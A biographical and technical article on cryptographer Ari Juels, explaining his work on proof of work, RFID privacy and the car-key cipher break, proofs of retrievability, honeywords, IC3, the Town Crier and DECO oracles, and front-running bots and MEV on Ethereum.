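# Ari Juels: cryptographer, blockchain researcher and novelist

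## Who is Ari Juels, and what posts has he held?

Ari Juels is an American computer scientist who works on cryptography, computer security and blockchains, the jointly kept ledgers behind cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin. He is a professor at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City. He also co-directs the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group that spans several universities, and is chief scientist of Chainlink Labs, which supplies blockchains with outside data. He previously spent 17 years at RSA Laboratories, the research arm of the security company RSA.

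In 1999 Juels and Markus Jakobsson coined "proof of work", the term for the heavy computation that later came to secure Bitcoin. At RSA he helped devise the proof of retrievability, a short test that lets a storage provider show that a client could still retrieve a whole file. He also helped devise the honeyword there, a false password stored beside the real one. If someone uses it, the password file has been stolen. In 2020 he was one of eight researchers who named and measured the profit available to whoever decides the order of transactions on a blockchain. He has also published two thrillers, *Tetraktys* (2009) and *The Oracle* (2024).

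### Latin, mathematics and black-box optimization

Juels earned his first degree, in Latin literature and mathematics, from Amherst College in Massachusetts in 1991, according to his September 2024 curriculum vitae. He completed a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1996 under Alistair Sinclair. His dissertation was *Topics in Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization*.

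Combinatorial optimization is the search for the best of a finite but enormous number of arrangements, such as the shortest route through fifty towns or the quickest schedule for a factory's machines. In the black-box version, the algorithm cannot exploit the inner structure of the particular instance. Droste, Jansen and Wegener, in *Upper and Lower Bounds for Randomized Search Heuristics in Black-Box Optimization*, describe an algorithm that is given the problem but not the instance, and has to gather information about the instance as it runs. Similarly, a player of the board game Mastermind knows the rules but not the hidden code, and learns about the code only from the score of each guess.

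While at Berkeley, Juels wrote *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms* (1995) with Wattenberg. They asked whether genetic algorithms, a fashionable method, were outperforming stochastic hillclimbing, a very simple one. Genetic algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions and "breed" the better ones. Stochastic hillclimbing keeps a single candidate, changes it at random, accepts the change if the score is no worse, and repeats.

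One of their tests was to find a small logical program that reads eleven bits and uses three of them as an address to select one of the other eight. The hillclimber found a correct program within 40,000 evaluations in 98% of its runs, compared with 28% for a published genetic algorithm. The gap was much smaller on a standard problem of scheduling ten jobs on ten machines. The hillclimber's schedules averaged about 967 time units and the genetic algorithm's 977, while the best known schedule took 930. Juels and Wattenberg then built a new genetic algorithm around the hillclimber's representation of schedules, and it beat both, averaging about 956. They advised designers to try the simple method early, since it may perform better than the complicated one or else show how to improve it. They did not offer a general verdict on genetic algorithms, for which two test problems would be limited evidence.

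That work was closely related to cryptography, which needs search problems that are hard to solve. By 1998 Juels and Marcus Peinado had published *Hiding Cliques for Cryptographic Security*, about planting a secret group of mutually linked points in a random network where an attacker would struggle to find it.

### RSA, 1996 to 2013

Juels joined RSA Laboratories in the year he finished his doctorate. His CV gives these posts for the period, several of which overlap:

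| Years | Title | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–1998 | Research scientist | RSA Laboratories |
| 1998–1999 | Senior research scientist | RSA Laboratories |
| 1999–2007 | Principal research scientist | RSA Laboratories |
| 2005–2006 | Co-founder | RavenWhite Inc. |
| 2007–2010 | Chief scientist | RSA Laboratories |
| 2007–2013 | Director | RSA Laboratories |
| 2010–2013 | Chief scientist | RSA, the security division of EMC |
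| 2010–2013 | Distinguished engineer | EMC Corporation |

Juels was chief scientist of the laboratory from 2007 to 2010. In 2010 he became chief scientist of RSA as a whole, which by then was a division of the data-storage company EMC, and he continued to direct the laboratory until he left. Wikipedia's article *Ari Juels* combines the two posts into a single role as chief scientist at RSA, starting in 2007.

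Juels was promoted in 2007 after Burt Kaliski, the laboratory's previous chief scientist, left. EMC (2007) announced in May that Kaliski would lead a new network linking the company's researchers with universities and customers, with support from Juels as head of RSA Laboratories. The two published their paper on proofs of retrievability the same year.

Much of Juels's research in the 2000s concerned RFID tags, small chips that identify an object or person by radio to a nearby reader. Office door badges usually contain one, as do modern passports. The tags pose a privacy problem because they may respond to any reader in range without the owner noticing. The cheapest ones also have too little computing power for ordinary cryptography. Juels called them "five-cent computers" in the title of a 2004 talk.

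### Cornell Tech, IC3 and Chainlink

Juels left RSA in 2013 and in 2014 became a professor at the Jacobs Technion-Cornell Institute, which Cornell and the Technion, an Israeli university, run at Cornell Tech. Since 2019 he has held an endowed chair there as the Weill Family Foundation and Joan and Sanford I. Weill Professor. He says he became co-director of IC3 in 2016, and Biometric Update's *Cornell Tech adds four of the world's leading cybersecurity experts to faculty* called him co-director that January. His home page also describes him as a co-founder of IC3.

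On 29 August 2020, Chainlink (2020) announced that Juels would join Chainlink Labs as chief scientist to direct its research. It also announced that it had acquired DECO, a method for proving facts about data from a website, from Cornell. Juels kept his chair and his role at IC3.

Juels appears to still hold all three posts as of late 2026. Chainlink Labs' *Inventing the onchain future* listed him as chief scientist in June 2026, his home page listed all three positions in August, and news outlets had reported no change by early December. He now counts AI security among his interests, along with blockchains, applied cryptography and privacy. An AI Institutes directory also lists him as a faculty researcher at AI-LEAF, a lesser affiliation.

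Four ideas recur in his blockchain research, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a traveller wants insurance that pays $200 if a flight lands more than two hours late.

The first idea is the blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that no single party can easily change or stop it. In his written testimony to Congress, *Statement of Prof. Ari Juels* (2022), Juels compared it to a digital bulletin board on which everyone in the world sees the same messages in the same order and nobody can remove one. If the messages are payments ("I, Alice, send one dollar to Bob"), anyone can add them up to work out how much each person has. An ordinary web server could host such a board, but the board would fail whenever the server crashed or a hacker got in.

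A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold and pay out money according to fixed rules. Here it would hold the traveller's premium and the insurer's $200, then release the money to one side or the other once the plane landed. Neither side could back out afterwards, and no claims department would have to approve the payment.

The program cannot find out on its own when the plane landed. Every computer that maintains the blockchain has to run the program and reach the same result, so they can't each check an airline's website, where they might get different answers. The contract therefore needs an oracle, a service that brings outside data to a smart contract. The oracle reads the arrival time from the website and posts it to the blockchain.

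The traveller and the insurer must then trust whoever runs the oracle, who could post a false time, perhaps for a bribe. One remedy is to run the oracle's software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that keeps a program's data secret, even from the machine's owner, and can prove which program ran. Both parties can then check that the arrival time came from the agreed program, and the operator never sees the traveller's booking details. Both still have to trust the airline's website to be right, and they have to trust the maker of the chip.

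### Public service and the 2022 testimony

Juels has advised two regulators. The first was the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications. It formed its Technological Advisory Council on 21 October 2010, for two years, to advise it on innovation and technology policy. Radio World listed Juels as EMC's representative on the council, and his CV dates the role to 2010–11, though it calls the body the "FCC Technical Advisory Board". From 2022 to 2024 he sat on the Virtual Currency and Blockchain Advisory Board of the New York State Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator.

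Juels's best-documented public advice is his testimony of 20 January 2022 to the Oversight and Investigations subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, at a hearing on the energy use of blockchains. He told members that if they remembered one thing, it should be that "Bitcoin does not equal blockchain."

The argument depends on how a blockchain decides who may add to it. Under proof of work, Bitcoin's method, computers known as miners race to solve mathematical puzzles and earn bitcoin, and those with more computing power win more often. The high cost of taking over the system makes it hard for any one party to do so. Proof of work also uses a lot of electricity by design. Juels put Bitcoin's consumption at about half a percent of the world's electricity supply, more than Argentina uses. Under proof of stake, participants commit cryptocurrency instead of computation, which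 eliminates most of the electricity use. Nearly all new blockchains already worked that way, he said, and Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, planned to switch. Lawmakers could therefore support blockchains without supporting Bitcoin's energy use. He added that the 1999 paper that introduced the term "proof of work" had described the waste a decade before Bitcoin existed, and was about how to recycle the computation.

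In the supplementary notes, Juels answered the usual defences of mining. He argued that more efficient mining machines do not reduce total electricity consumption, because a miner's income depends on its share of the total computing power, so everyone upgrades. Renewable electricity was better than the alternative, but mining might crowd out other uses for it, and miners follow cheap power. When China banned mining, many miners moved to Kazakhstan, which has some of the dirtiest electricity in the world. In response to the claim that proof of work keeps control widely spread, he pointed out that four mining pools (groups whose operators direct many members' machines) held more than half of Bitcoin's mining power that week. He conceded that other blockchains had similar problems with concentration.

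Juels was more careful on security, where the case was least settled. Proof of work ties a ledger to physical equipment and electricity, and he granted that a proof-of-stake ledger is in theory easier to forge. But he pointed out that proof-of-stake systems were already securing hundreds of billions of dollars, which gave attackers a strong incentive. None of the important ones had suffered a fundamental attack, while several medium-sized proof-of-work systems had. That record is decent evidence, though it covered only a few years. Ethereum switched to proof of stake in September 2022, eight months after the hearing, and Bitcoin still uses proof of work.

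Most of the other witnesses did not deny the energy use but spoke about what digital assets add to the economy, as reported in Blockworks' *Industry Execs Make Case For Crypto Mining Before Congress*. John Belizaire, the chief executive of Soluna Computing, said after the hearing that the industry could speed up the adoption of renewable energy. Juels was a technical adviser to Soluna at the time, which he disclosed along with his job at Chainlink Labs, IC3's industry funding and his own cryptocurrency holdings. His scepticism about mining fitted poorly with Belizaire's case, but his praise for blockchains that run smart contracts suited Chainlink's business of serving them.

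### Honours and former students

*MIT Technology Review* put Juels on its 2004 list of 100 innovators under 35. He later received two "test of time" awards, which conferences give to papers that have proved influential years after publication. The ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security gave him one in 2022 for a 2012 paper, written with three colleagues, on how one customer of a cloud service could steal secret keys from another on the same machine.

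The other award came in 2019 from the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). According to the symposium's 2019 page, Juels and John Brainard received it for "Client Puzzles", a 1999 paper on protecting servers from floods of bogus connection requests. The paper was then the sixth most cited of the symposium's papers from 1995 to 2009. Juels's CV lists the award under "Client Puzzles" in its honours section, but its publications section mistakenly lists it under another 1999 paper, "A Fuzzy Commitment Scheme", which appeared at a different conference. Three papers received the award in 2019, its first year, according to the Internet Society's *NDSS 2019 Honors Timeless Papers*.

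Chainlink has paid him an odder compliment. The smallest unit of its cryptocurrency, LINK, is the juel.

His former students and postdoctoral researchers have continued the work at universities and companies. Fan Zhang, who created the oracle systems Town Crier and DECO during his doctorate, is an assistant professor at Yale and an adviser to Chainlink Labs. Steven Goldfeder, a former postdoc, runs the company behind Arbitrum, a network that processes Ethereum transactions at lower cost. Phil Daian, who was lead author on the 2020 paper on transaction ordering, went to Flashbots, which works on the problem the paper described. Of the eight former students on Juels's home page, three took academic posts and five went to blockchain organisations, one of them Chainlink Labs.

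## What did he invent and break at RSA Laboratories?

In 1999 Juels published two papers on making a computer do a measurable amount of work. "Client Puzzles", written with John Brainard, proposes a defence against floods of connection requests. A server sets aside a little memory for each request and waits for the other side to complete the connection. An attacker who sends thousands of requests and completes none can fill that memory, so the server turns honest users away.

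Under Juels and Brainard's scheme, a server under attack answers each request with a small puzzle and reserves no memory for it until the client returns a solution. The puzzle uses a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string of bits and can't feasibly be reversed. The server sends the output and most of the input, and the client finds the missing bits by trial and error. With 20 bits missing, this takes about half a million tries on average, but the server can check the answer in one. The delay is barely noticeable to an honest user solving a single puzzle, but an attacker has to solve thousands. The defence is weaker against an attacker who can split the work among thousands of hijacked machines.

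In "Proofs of Work and Bread Pudding Protocols", Juels and Jakobsson coined the term "proof of work" and formally defined it as a demonstration that someone has done a certain amount of computation within a certain time. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor had already proposed the idea in 1992. They suggested that email senders do a modest computation for each message, which would be a heavy burden only for people sending in bulk. Jakobsson and Juels added a way to reuse the computation, for example to mint coins for a digital payment scheme called MicroMint. They named their protocols after bread pudding because it uses up stale bread.

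### RFID: blocking tags and breaking them

In the early 2000s, manufacturers and shops were planning to replace barcodes with RFID tags. A barcode identifies a type of product and has to be visible to the scanner, whereas a tag can transmit a serial number unique to one item through a bag or a coat. A stranger with a reader might learn what medicine someone was carrying, or track someone by detecting the same pair of shoes in different places. Shops could disable the tags at the till, but customers could then no longer use them later, for example to return goods without a receipt.

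Juels proposed another answer in 2003 with Michael Szydlo and Ronald Rivest, the MIT cryptographer who is the "R" in RSA. Their "blocker tag" exploits the way a reader searches for tags. A reader can't decode many tags transmitting at once, so it has to single them out. A method called tree walking does this one bit at a time. The reader queries all the tags in range for the first bit of their serial numbers. If some send 0 and others 1, the signals collide, and the reader queries each group separately for the next bit, continuing until it has isolated every tag.

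The blocker tag sends both 0 and 1 every time, so the reader detects a collision at every step, as if every possible serial number were present. A 96-bit serial number has about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> possible values, so the search never finishes.

A tag that blocked everything would also disrupt the shop's readers, so the researchers made the blocking selective. The blocker might respond only in the half of the tree where serial numbers start with 1. Goods on the shelf would have numbers starting with 0, and the till would change that bit to 1 when it recorded a sale. The shop could still count its stock while a customer with a blocker walked past. However, a shoplifter could build a blocker for the whole tree and hide goods from the shop's readers. The blocker also has to suit the search method the readers use.

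Some tags did have enough computing power for cryptography. In 2005, Juels and five colleagues, most of them at Johns Hopkins University, examined a Texas Instruments tag used in millions of car keys and in the Speedpass key fobs that drivers used to pay for fuel. The car or fuel pump sends the tag a random number. The tag combines that number with its secret key and returns the result, which the car or pump compares with its own calculation. An eavesdropper can't reuse a recorded reply because the next random number will be different.

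The weakness was the 40-bit key. There are about 1.1 trillion (2<sup>40</sup>) possible keys, few enough for specialised hardware to try them all. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 128-bit key would have made the search infeasible. Texas Instruments had kept the cipher secret, but the team worked it out from the tags' responses. They then recovered the keys of five test tags in under two hours, and used a simulated tag to start a car and buy fuel.

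According to Juels's CV, the study won the best student paper award at the USENIX Security conference and, in 2007, a prize for research on privacy technology. Texas Instruments later sold a version with an 80-bit key, but in 2018 researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium showed that the Tesla Model S key fob still used the old cipher and that they could clone the fob in seconds.

Juels also worked on a 2007 study of first-generation RFID credit cards. The cards sent the holder's name, and often the card number and expiry date, unencrypted to any reader that requested them.

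### Proofs of retrievability

A client who stores a backup with an outside company may not need it for years, and the company can save money by moving it to slower storage or deleting parts that nobody is likely to request. The client could check the file by downloading all of it regularly, but that uses a lot of bandwidth. The client could instead ask the provider for a hash of the file, mixed with a fresh secret key each time, but then the provider has to read the entire file for every check, and the client has to store a precomputed answer for each one.

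Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, designed a check that reads only a few hundred or a few thousand small blocks, however large the file. The client prepares the file in four steps before uploading it:

1. Error correction: the client divides the file into chunks and adds redundant blocks to each. In their main example, 223 blocks become 255, and the client can still recover the chunk if up to 16 of the 255 are wrong.
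2. Encryption: the client encrypts each block, so that its contents look random.
3. Hidden check blocks: the client adds random-looking blocks called sentinels, which it can regenerate from a secret key. The provider can't tell them from encrypted data.
4. Shuffling: the client uses a secret key to scatter all the blocks. Without this step, a provider could find the blocks of a single chunk and delete them all without touching a sentinel.

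To check the file, the client names the positions of some sentinels and the provider returns the blocks stored there. Suppose 1% of all blocks are damaged and the client checks 500 sentinels. Each sentinel has a 99% chance of being intact, so the chance of missing the damage is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%.

Spot checks would usually miss much smaller damage. If one block in 100,000 were damaged, 500 checks would miss it more than 99% of the time. But the error-correcting code can repair damage on that scale. Even if 1% of blocks were damaged, a chunk of 255 blocks would contain fewer than three bad ones on average, and the code can repair up to 16. A provider would have to damage far more of the file to make it unrecoverable, and the spot checks would almost certainly detect that.

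Juels and Kaliski proved a weaker guarantee than this simple calculation suggests. If a fraction ε of the blocks is damaged and the client checks q sentinels, the probability of detection is at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)<sup>q</sup>, or about 71% in the example above. The bound is lower because it also covers an erratic provider, which may return a "damaged" block correctly up to three-quarters of the time. But after twelve checks, the chance that all of them miss the damage is below one in a million.

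The original scheme allows only a limited number of checks, because once the client asks for a sentinel, the provider knows where it is and could keep that block while deleting others. In Juels and Kaliski's example, a 2-gigabyte file has a million sentinels and each check uses 1,000 of them, so the client can make 1,000 checks, or one a day for almost three years. The redundancy and sentinels together enlarge the file by about 15%.

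Juels and Kaliski described a way round the limit in the same paper. The client attaches a short code, computed with a secret key, to every few blocks instead of adding sentinels. It can then verify any part of the file as often as it likes, because the test no longer depends on hiding which blocks are the checks. The file grows by about 16.5% instead of 15%. But the provider must send back all the blocks being checked, whereas it can combine sentinels into one short reply.

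Meanwhile, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues had developed a similar check on random blocks in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (2007). The replies were short, and the client had to keep only a small, fixed amount of data. Juels and Kaliski called the method elegant but heavy on computation. They also noted that its definition of security concerned correct answers to the checks and did not directly establish that the client could get the file back. In *Compact Proofs of Retrievability* (2008), Shacham and Waters combined the advantages of both approaches. Their codes allow unlimited checks, and the provider can merge many blocks and their codes into one short answer. Shacham and Waters also gave the first full security proofs against arbitrary cheating under Juels and Kaliski's definition. One of their schemes lets anyone, not just the client, carry out the check.

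A proof of retrievability can't force a provider to return a file. A provider could pass every check and then refuse the final download. The definition excludes this case by assuming that the provider treats checks and retrieval requests alike. The original scheme was also designed for files that never change. If a client edits a few blocks, the provider learns that those blocks are not sentinels and can tamper with them with less risk of being caught. The client's best protection is to keep copies with several providers and move the data when one of them fails a check.

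### Honeywords

Websites normally store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A thief who steals the hashes can still recover passwords by hashing guesses and looking for matches, without contacting the website. When the thief logs in with a recovered password, nothing about the login looks unusual.

In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) proposed storing several passwords for each account, only one of them real. They took the word "honeyword" from Kamouflage, an earlier system that hid a user's list of saved passwords among false lists. In their version, the website stores the hashes of an account's passwords in random order (they recommended 20 passwords per account). A separate, well-protected computer called the honeychecker stores only the position of the real password.

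Suppose Alice's real password is number 7. When someone tries to log in as Alice, the website hashes what they typed and looks for it among her 20 entries. If there is no match, it treats the attempt as an ordinary wrong password. If there is a match, it sends the position to the honeychecker, which accepts number 7 and raises an alarm for any other. Depending on its policy, the website might then lock Alice's account, silently alert an administrator, or make every user choose a new password. A thief who breaks into only the honeychecker gets positions but no passwords.

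If the decoys are perfectly convincing, a thief who has recovered all 20 passwords can only pick one at random. The guess is right 5% of the time and raises the alarm the other 95%. Juels and Rivest call a method "ε-flat" if ε is the best success rate any thief can achieve with one guess. The ideal ε for k passwords is 1/k, or 0.05 here. They argued that even a 25% chance of an alarm could be enough to reveal large-scale use of a stolen file.

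They also worked out the thief's best strategy. Let U(x) be the probability that a user chooses password x, and G(x) the probability that the decoy generator produces it. The thief should try the password with the highest ratio U(x)/G(x), which is the one most typical of a user compared with the generator. The decoys are perfect only if this ratio is the same for every password on the list.

That is difficult to achieve. One of their methods changes the last few characters of the real password at random, so "dolphin1987" might get the decoy "dolphin4063", but the year makes the real password easy to spot. Another method generates decoys from a statistical model of leaked passwords, but it may not produce anything like a password with personal meaning. One method with ideal flatness adds three random digits to the password the user proposes, but the user then has to remember them.

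Decoys that are too predictable also make false alarms easy to trigger. Someone who knows Alice's password, perhaps through a phishing email, could set one off by entering likely variations of it. If the decoys differ from the real password only in two digits, each guess has a 19 in 99 chance of matching one. If an administrator responds to every alarm by resetting all the passwords, pranksters could easily shut the site down.

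### How convincing are the decoys?

Juels and Rivest had supported their methods with reasoning, not experiments on real passwords. In *A Security Analysis of Honeywords* (2018), Wang, Cheng and colleagues tested four of the 2013 methods on 104 million passwords from ten leaked collections. They generated 19 decoys for each password, then measured how often an attacker would pick the real one on the first guess.

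| What the attacker uses | Real password found | Alarm raised |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful (perfect decoys) | 5% | 95% |
| How common each password is in leaked data | 29–33% | 67–71% |
| More advanced statistical models of passwords | 34–49% | 51–66% |
| Personal details, such as name and birthday | 57–68% | 32–43% |

The basic attack is to try the most popular password on the list. Many people choose the same few passwords, and randomly changing a popular password usually produces an unpopular one.

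Even at 68%, the worst of these figures, a thief who tried ten accounts at random would have only about a 2% chance of avoiding every decoy and not setting off the alarm. A thief can do better by choosing which accounts to attack. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues pooled the real passwords and decoys from all the accounts and tried the most popular ones first. Among 8.1 million accounts, the attacker found at least 615,664 real passwords before entering 10,000 decoys, or about 60 for each decoy. Perfect decoys would have limited the attacker to 526 real passwords.

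Two of their assumptions favoured the attacker. They chose the limit of 10,000 decoy entries themselves, and a website could react much sooner. They also trained the attack on one half of a site's passwords and tested it on the other, so the attacker knew the habits of that site's users unusually well. They defended this by arguing that so many sites have leaked passwords that a thief can usually find a close match. That seems reasonable for a large site, but less so for one with unusual users.

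Any such experiment can also underestimate the danger, because a better attack may exist. *Bayesian Advantage of Re-Identification Attack in the Shuffle Model* (2025) addresses this by analysing the strongest possible thief, who knows exactly how likely people are to choose each password. In earlier studies, the thief had only a sample of leaked passwords, and researchers had to devise attacks by trial and error.

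Other researchers have tried to make better decoys. Yu and Vargas Martin (2022), in *Targeted Honeyword Generation with Language Models*, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write decoys that keep the personal details in the real password, so that a name or birthday no longer reveals which password is real. The same year, Wang and other colleagues published generators that combined statistical password models with users' personal details. These performed well against thieves who had the same details.

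Honeywords did less well against a thief who knows the user's passwords on other sites. This threat is realistic because people reuse passwords and billions of stolen ones are in circulation. Huang, Bauer and Reiter (2024), in *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy*, tested existing generators against it. When the decoys look unlike the real password, the thief can pick out the real one by its resemblance to the user's other passwords. Making the decoys more similar lets an outsider who knows the real password guess them and cause false alarms. None of the generators kept both missed thefts and false alarms low. Two methods that Huang and colleagues adapted from password-guessing software missed slightly fewer thefts but still allowed many false alarms.

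*Making the Memorable Unguessable*, a 2026 proposal by Adjei and Vargas Martin, avoids imitating the user's password. It cuts the user's personal details into four-character fragments, then makes 20 passwords, each joining three fragments with a random digit and a random symbol. The user picks one, and the other 19 become the decoys. Attackers who knew the method and the personal details did only marginally better than chance at finding the real password.

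This resembles an option that Juels and Rivest had already shown to be perfectly flat, in which the system picks one password at random from a list. In the new scheme the user picks, and people may have predictable preferences. The experiment was a weak test for such preferences because 850 of its 1,000 user records were synthetic. Adjei and Vargas Martin also excluded password reuse from their study, so they did not test the attack that had defeated the earlier generators. Users see all 20 passwords when they choose, so some may later type a decoy by mistake.

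Better decoys may not be enough to get honeywords into use. In *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security*, Das and Kundu (2025) found that no major login platform had adopted honeywords after more than a decade of research. They attribute this to engineering problems as well as the quality of the decoys. Common login systems have no standard way to add a honeychecker, so a company would have to rebuild and retest part of its login process. Most security teams also already have other tools for spotting suspicious logins, with established procedures for handling the alerts.

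## What has he done at Cornell Tech, IC3 and Chainlink?

At Cornell Tech, Juels turned mainly to blockchains, and much of that research came out of IC3. The group started in July 2015 with about $3 million from the US National Science Foundation. CoinDesk's *US Government Funds $3 Million Cryptocurrency Research Initiative* (2015) named Elaine Shi as principal investigator, along with Emin Gün Sirer of Cornell, Dawn Song of Berkeley and three researchers at the University of Maryland. It did not list Juels, although he calls himself a co-founder. Shi told CoinDesk that programmers very easily make mistakes in smart contracts, which can lose people's money for good.

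IC3 is based at Juels's institute at Cornell Tech and now has faculty members at ten universities, including Berkeley, ETH Zurich and the Technion. Members raise money together, then compete for it in two internal grant rounds a year. IC3 requires every project funded by its industry partners to be open source. Those partners have included IBM, Intel, J.P. Morgan, the Ethereum Foundation and Chainlink. The co-directors meet monthly and work together so closely that, under IC3's peer-review policy, they do not review one another's papers. IC3 also runs conferences and an annual week-long camp for blockchain programmers.

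### Getting web data into a smart contract

Juels and his students built two systems that give a smart contract's users a reason to believe what its oracle reports.

*Town Crier* (Zhang, Cecchetti and colleagues, 2016) puts the oracle inside SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment. When a contract requests a fact, such as a flight's arrival time, a program in the protected part of the chip opens an encrypted connection to a website, extracts the answer and signs it with a key that never leaves the chip. The contract accepts only answers with that signature. The program can also log in with a customer's password to fetch private data.

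But by 2019, researchers had found several attacks on SGX. A contract could reduce the risk of a false answer by comparing answers from several chips, but a single compromised chip could still leak a customer's password.

In response, *DECO* (Zhang, Maram et al., 2019) presented an oracle that needs no special hardware and no help from the website. Suppose Bob wants to prove to a lender's smart contract that he has more than $1,000 in the bank. He could easily fake a screenshot, and he could also fake a recording of his encrypted session with the bank. Under TLS, the standard encryption for websites, the bank proves its identity with a digital signature at the start of the session, but it doesn't sign the pages it sends afterwards. Instead, each message carries a short tag computed from the message and a secret key. Bob's computer has the same key as the bank, so he could write a fake bank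 statement and compute a valid tag for it.

DECO keeps part of that key from Bob until he can no longer change anything. An oracle node, a computer that acts for the smart contract, joins the session without the bank noticing:

1. Handshake: normally the customer and the bank each choose a secret number, and both can then compute a shared secret. Here Bob chooses *b*, the oracle chooses *v*, and Bob sends the bank a public value that combines them. If the bank's number is *s*, the shared secret is *s*(*b* + *v*)*G* = *sbG* + *svG*, where *G* is a publicly known point on an elliptic curve. Bob can compute only the first part and the oracle only the second. From these parts they jointly derive the session keys. Bob gets the key for encrypting and decrypting messages, but he and the oracle each get only a share of the key for the tags.
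2. Query: Bob writes his request to the bank, including his login details. He and the oracle compute its tag together, using a method that shows neither of them the other's secrets. The bank receives a normal request and replies.
3. Commitment: Bob sends the oracle the encrypted request and reply. Only then does the oracle give him its share of the tag key. He could now forge a tag, but he has already handed over the messages.
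4. Proof: Bob sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the oracle that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. It shows that the bank's reply has a valid tag and contains a balance above $1,000. The oracle doesn't learn the balance.

These steps apply to one family of TLS ciphers. In another common family, a single key does both jobs, and Bob and the oracle split that key instead.

Bob could still try to cheat by quoting the bank out of context. He might send customer service a message containing the text "balance: $5000", open his sent messages in the same session, and reveal only those words. The words would have come from the bank's website, so DECO also makes him prove that the number appears in the correct field of the page.

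In tests over a long-distance connection, the handshake took 2.85 seconds and the query 2.52 seconds. Generating the proof took another 3 to 13 seconds, depending on the application. That is fast enough for a loan application but slow for a price that changes every second.

Bob's data stays private even if every oracle node is corrupt, but the accuracy of the result depends on the nodes. A smart contract can't take part in the handshake, so it has to rely on a node to verify the proof. If Bob bribes the node, they can combine their key shares and forge the bank's reply. The contract's best protection is to require a majority of several independent nodes to agree.

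Neither system can guarantee that the information on the website is true, and Zhang and colleagues assume an honest server in their security definition. Adding more oracles that read the same page won't help, but a second, independent source might.

DECO also works without the website's permission or knowledge. This helps customers, because a bank can't restrict which of their data they take elsewhere, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that it raises legal questions.

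### Bots that pay to go first

A trader with accurate data can still lose out if someone else acts first. Juels was the last author of *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019), which studied this problem on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges, which are smart contracts for swapping one cryptocurrency for another. The paper appeared at a conference in 2020.

Ethereum then used miners, who grouped transactions into a new block about every 15 seconds. Transactions were public while they waited, and miners usually put those offering the highest fees first. When a bot spotted a profitable trade, other bots could copy it and offer a higher fee. The bot whose trade executed first took the profit, and the rest paid fees for their failed attempts.

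On 15 November 2018, for example, someone offered to buy an obscure token called Free Coin at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typo. A bot could buy the token cheaply and immediately sell it to them, gaining 0.79 ETH (Ethereum's currency), or about $267. Two bots competed for the trade by offering higher fees, starting at 25.1 gwei (billionths of an ETH) per unit of computation. Within five seconds the winning bid had reached 134.02 gwei, for a total fee of about $5. The loser's failed transaction cost roughly $1.50. The bots kept bidding for several more seconds, sending 85 bids in total in under 14 seconds.

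Daian and colleagues recorded such auctions for nine months from six computers around the world, because the blockchain doesn't store the replaced bids. They combined these recordings with the trades on the blockchain and counted only trades in which a bot gained in every currency it handled. These trades had brought in at least $6 million. The bots' true total was probably higher, because the researchers left out riskier strategies and many smaller exchanges.

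The winning bot kept a median of 65% of the revenue. Over time most bots settled on raising their own bids by 12.5% or 15%, close to the smallest increase that the most common Ethereum software allowed. Daian and colleagues showed that two bots could sustain this pattern without an explicit agreement if each threatened to bid away the whole profit when the other raised too much or too soon. They interpreted the bidding as a move towards such cooperation, at the miners' expense.

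The researchers also influenced the market they were studying. In August 2017, members of the team published an early warning about these trades and ran their own bot, which succeeded 58% of the time. Most of the bots that later dominated the market appeared soon afterwards. The team also released a tool for reducing transaction fees, and bots soon needed it to compete.

### How transaction order can destabilise a blockchain

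Miners could take these profits for themselves because they chose the order of transactions. Daian and colleagues called the total available to miners "miner extractable value". Ethereum no longer has miners, so the usual name is now "maximal extractable value" (MEV).

A blockchain is stable when miners earn more by adding to the latest block than by replacing it. Ethereum paid miners 3 ETH for a new block at the time, but in one block a bot took in 101.6 ETH by exploiting a pricing error at an exchange. Another miner might have earned more by making a rival version of that block and claiming the trade than by building on the original. That miner could have left some of the money for whoever built on the rival version, to give other miners a reason to do so.

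Daian and colleagues also described a "time-bandit attack", in which a miner rewrites a longer stretch of the blockchain's history. Suppose people buy $1 million worth of a token at $1 each in one day, and the price then rises to $3. The attacker rewrites that day to make itself the buyer in every trade, and so gets $3 million worth of tokens for $1 million. According to a website that tracked such costs, renting enough computing power to control Ethereum for 24 hours cost about $1.78 million, which would leave a profit of about $220,000.

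That calculation is weaker evidence than the record of the bots' bidding. It assumes that an attacker could rent so much equipment and sell the tokens without pushing down the price. Daian and colleagues also left open what would happen if several attackers competed. But they showed that the reward for breaking the rules could sometimes be far larger than the reward for following them. Earlier studies of Bitcoin had treated this as a problem for the distant future.

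Ethereum's move to proof of stake in 2022 made long rewrites of its history much more expensive, but whoever produces a block can still profit by choosing the order of its transactions. Juels has worked on removing that choice. With Mahimna Kelkar and others, he designed protocols in which the computers maintaining a blockchain report the order in which they received transactions, and the majority decides. When the majorities are circular, with most computers receiving A before B, most B before C, and most C before A, the protocols treat all three transactions as a single batch. In April 2021 Juels, Kelkar and Ittay Eyal made the moral case against miners profiting from transaction order in an opinion article for CoinDesk, "Miners, Front-Running-as-a-Service Is Theft".

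### A pyramid scheme and stolen models

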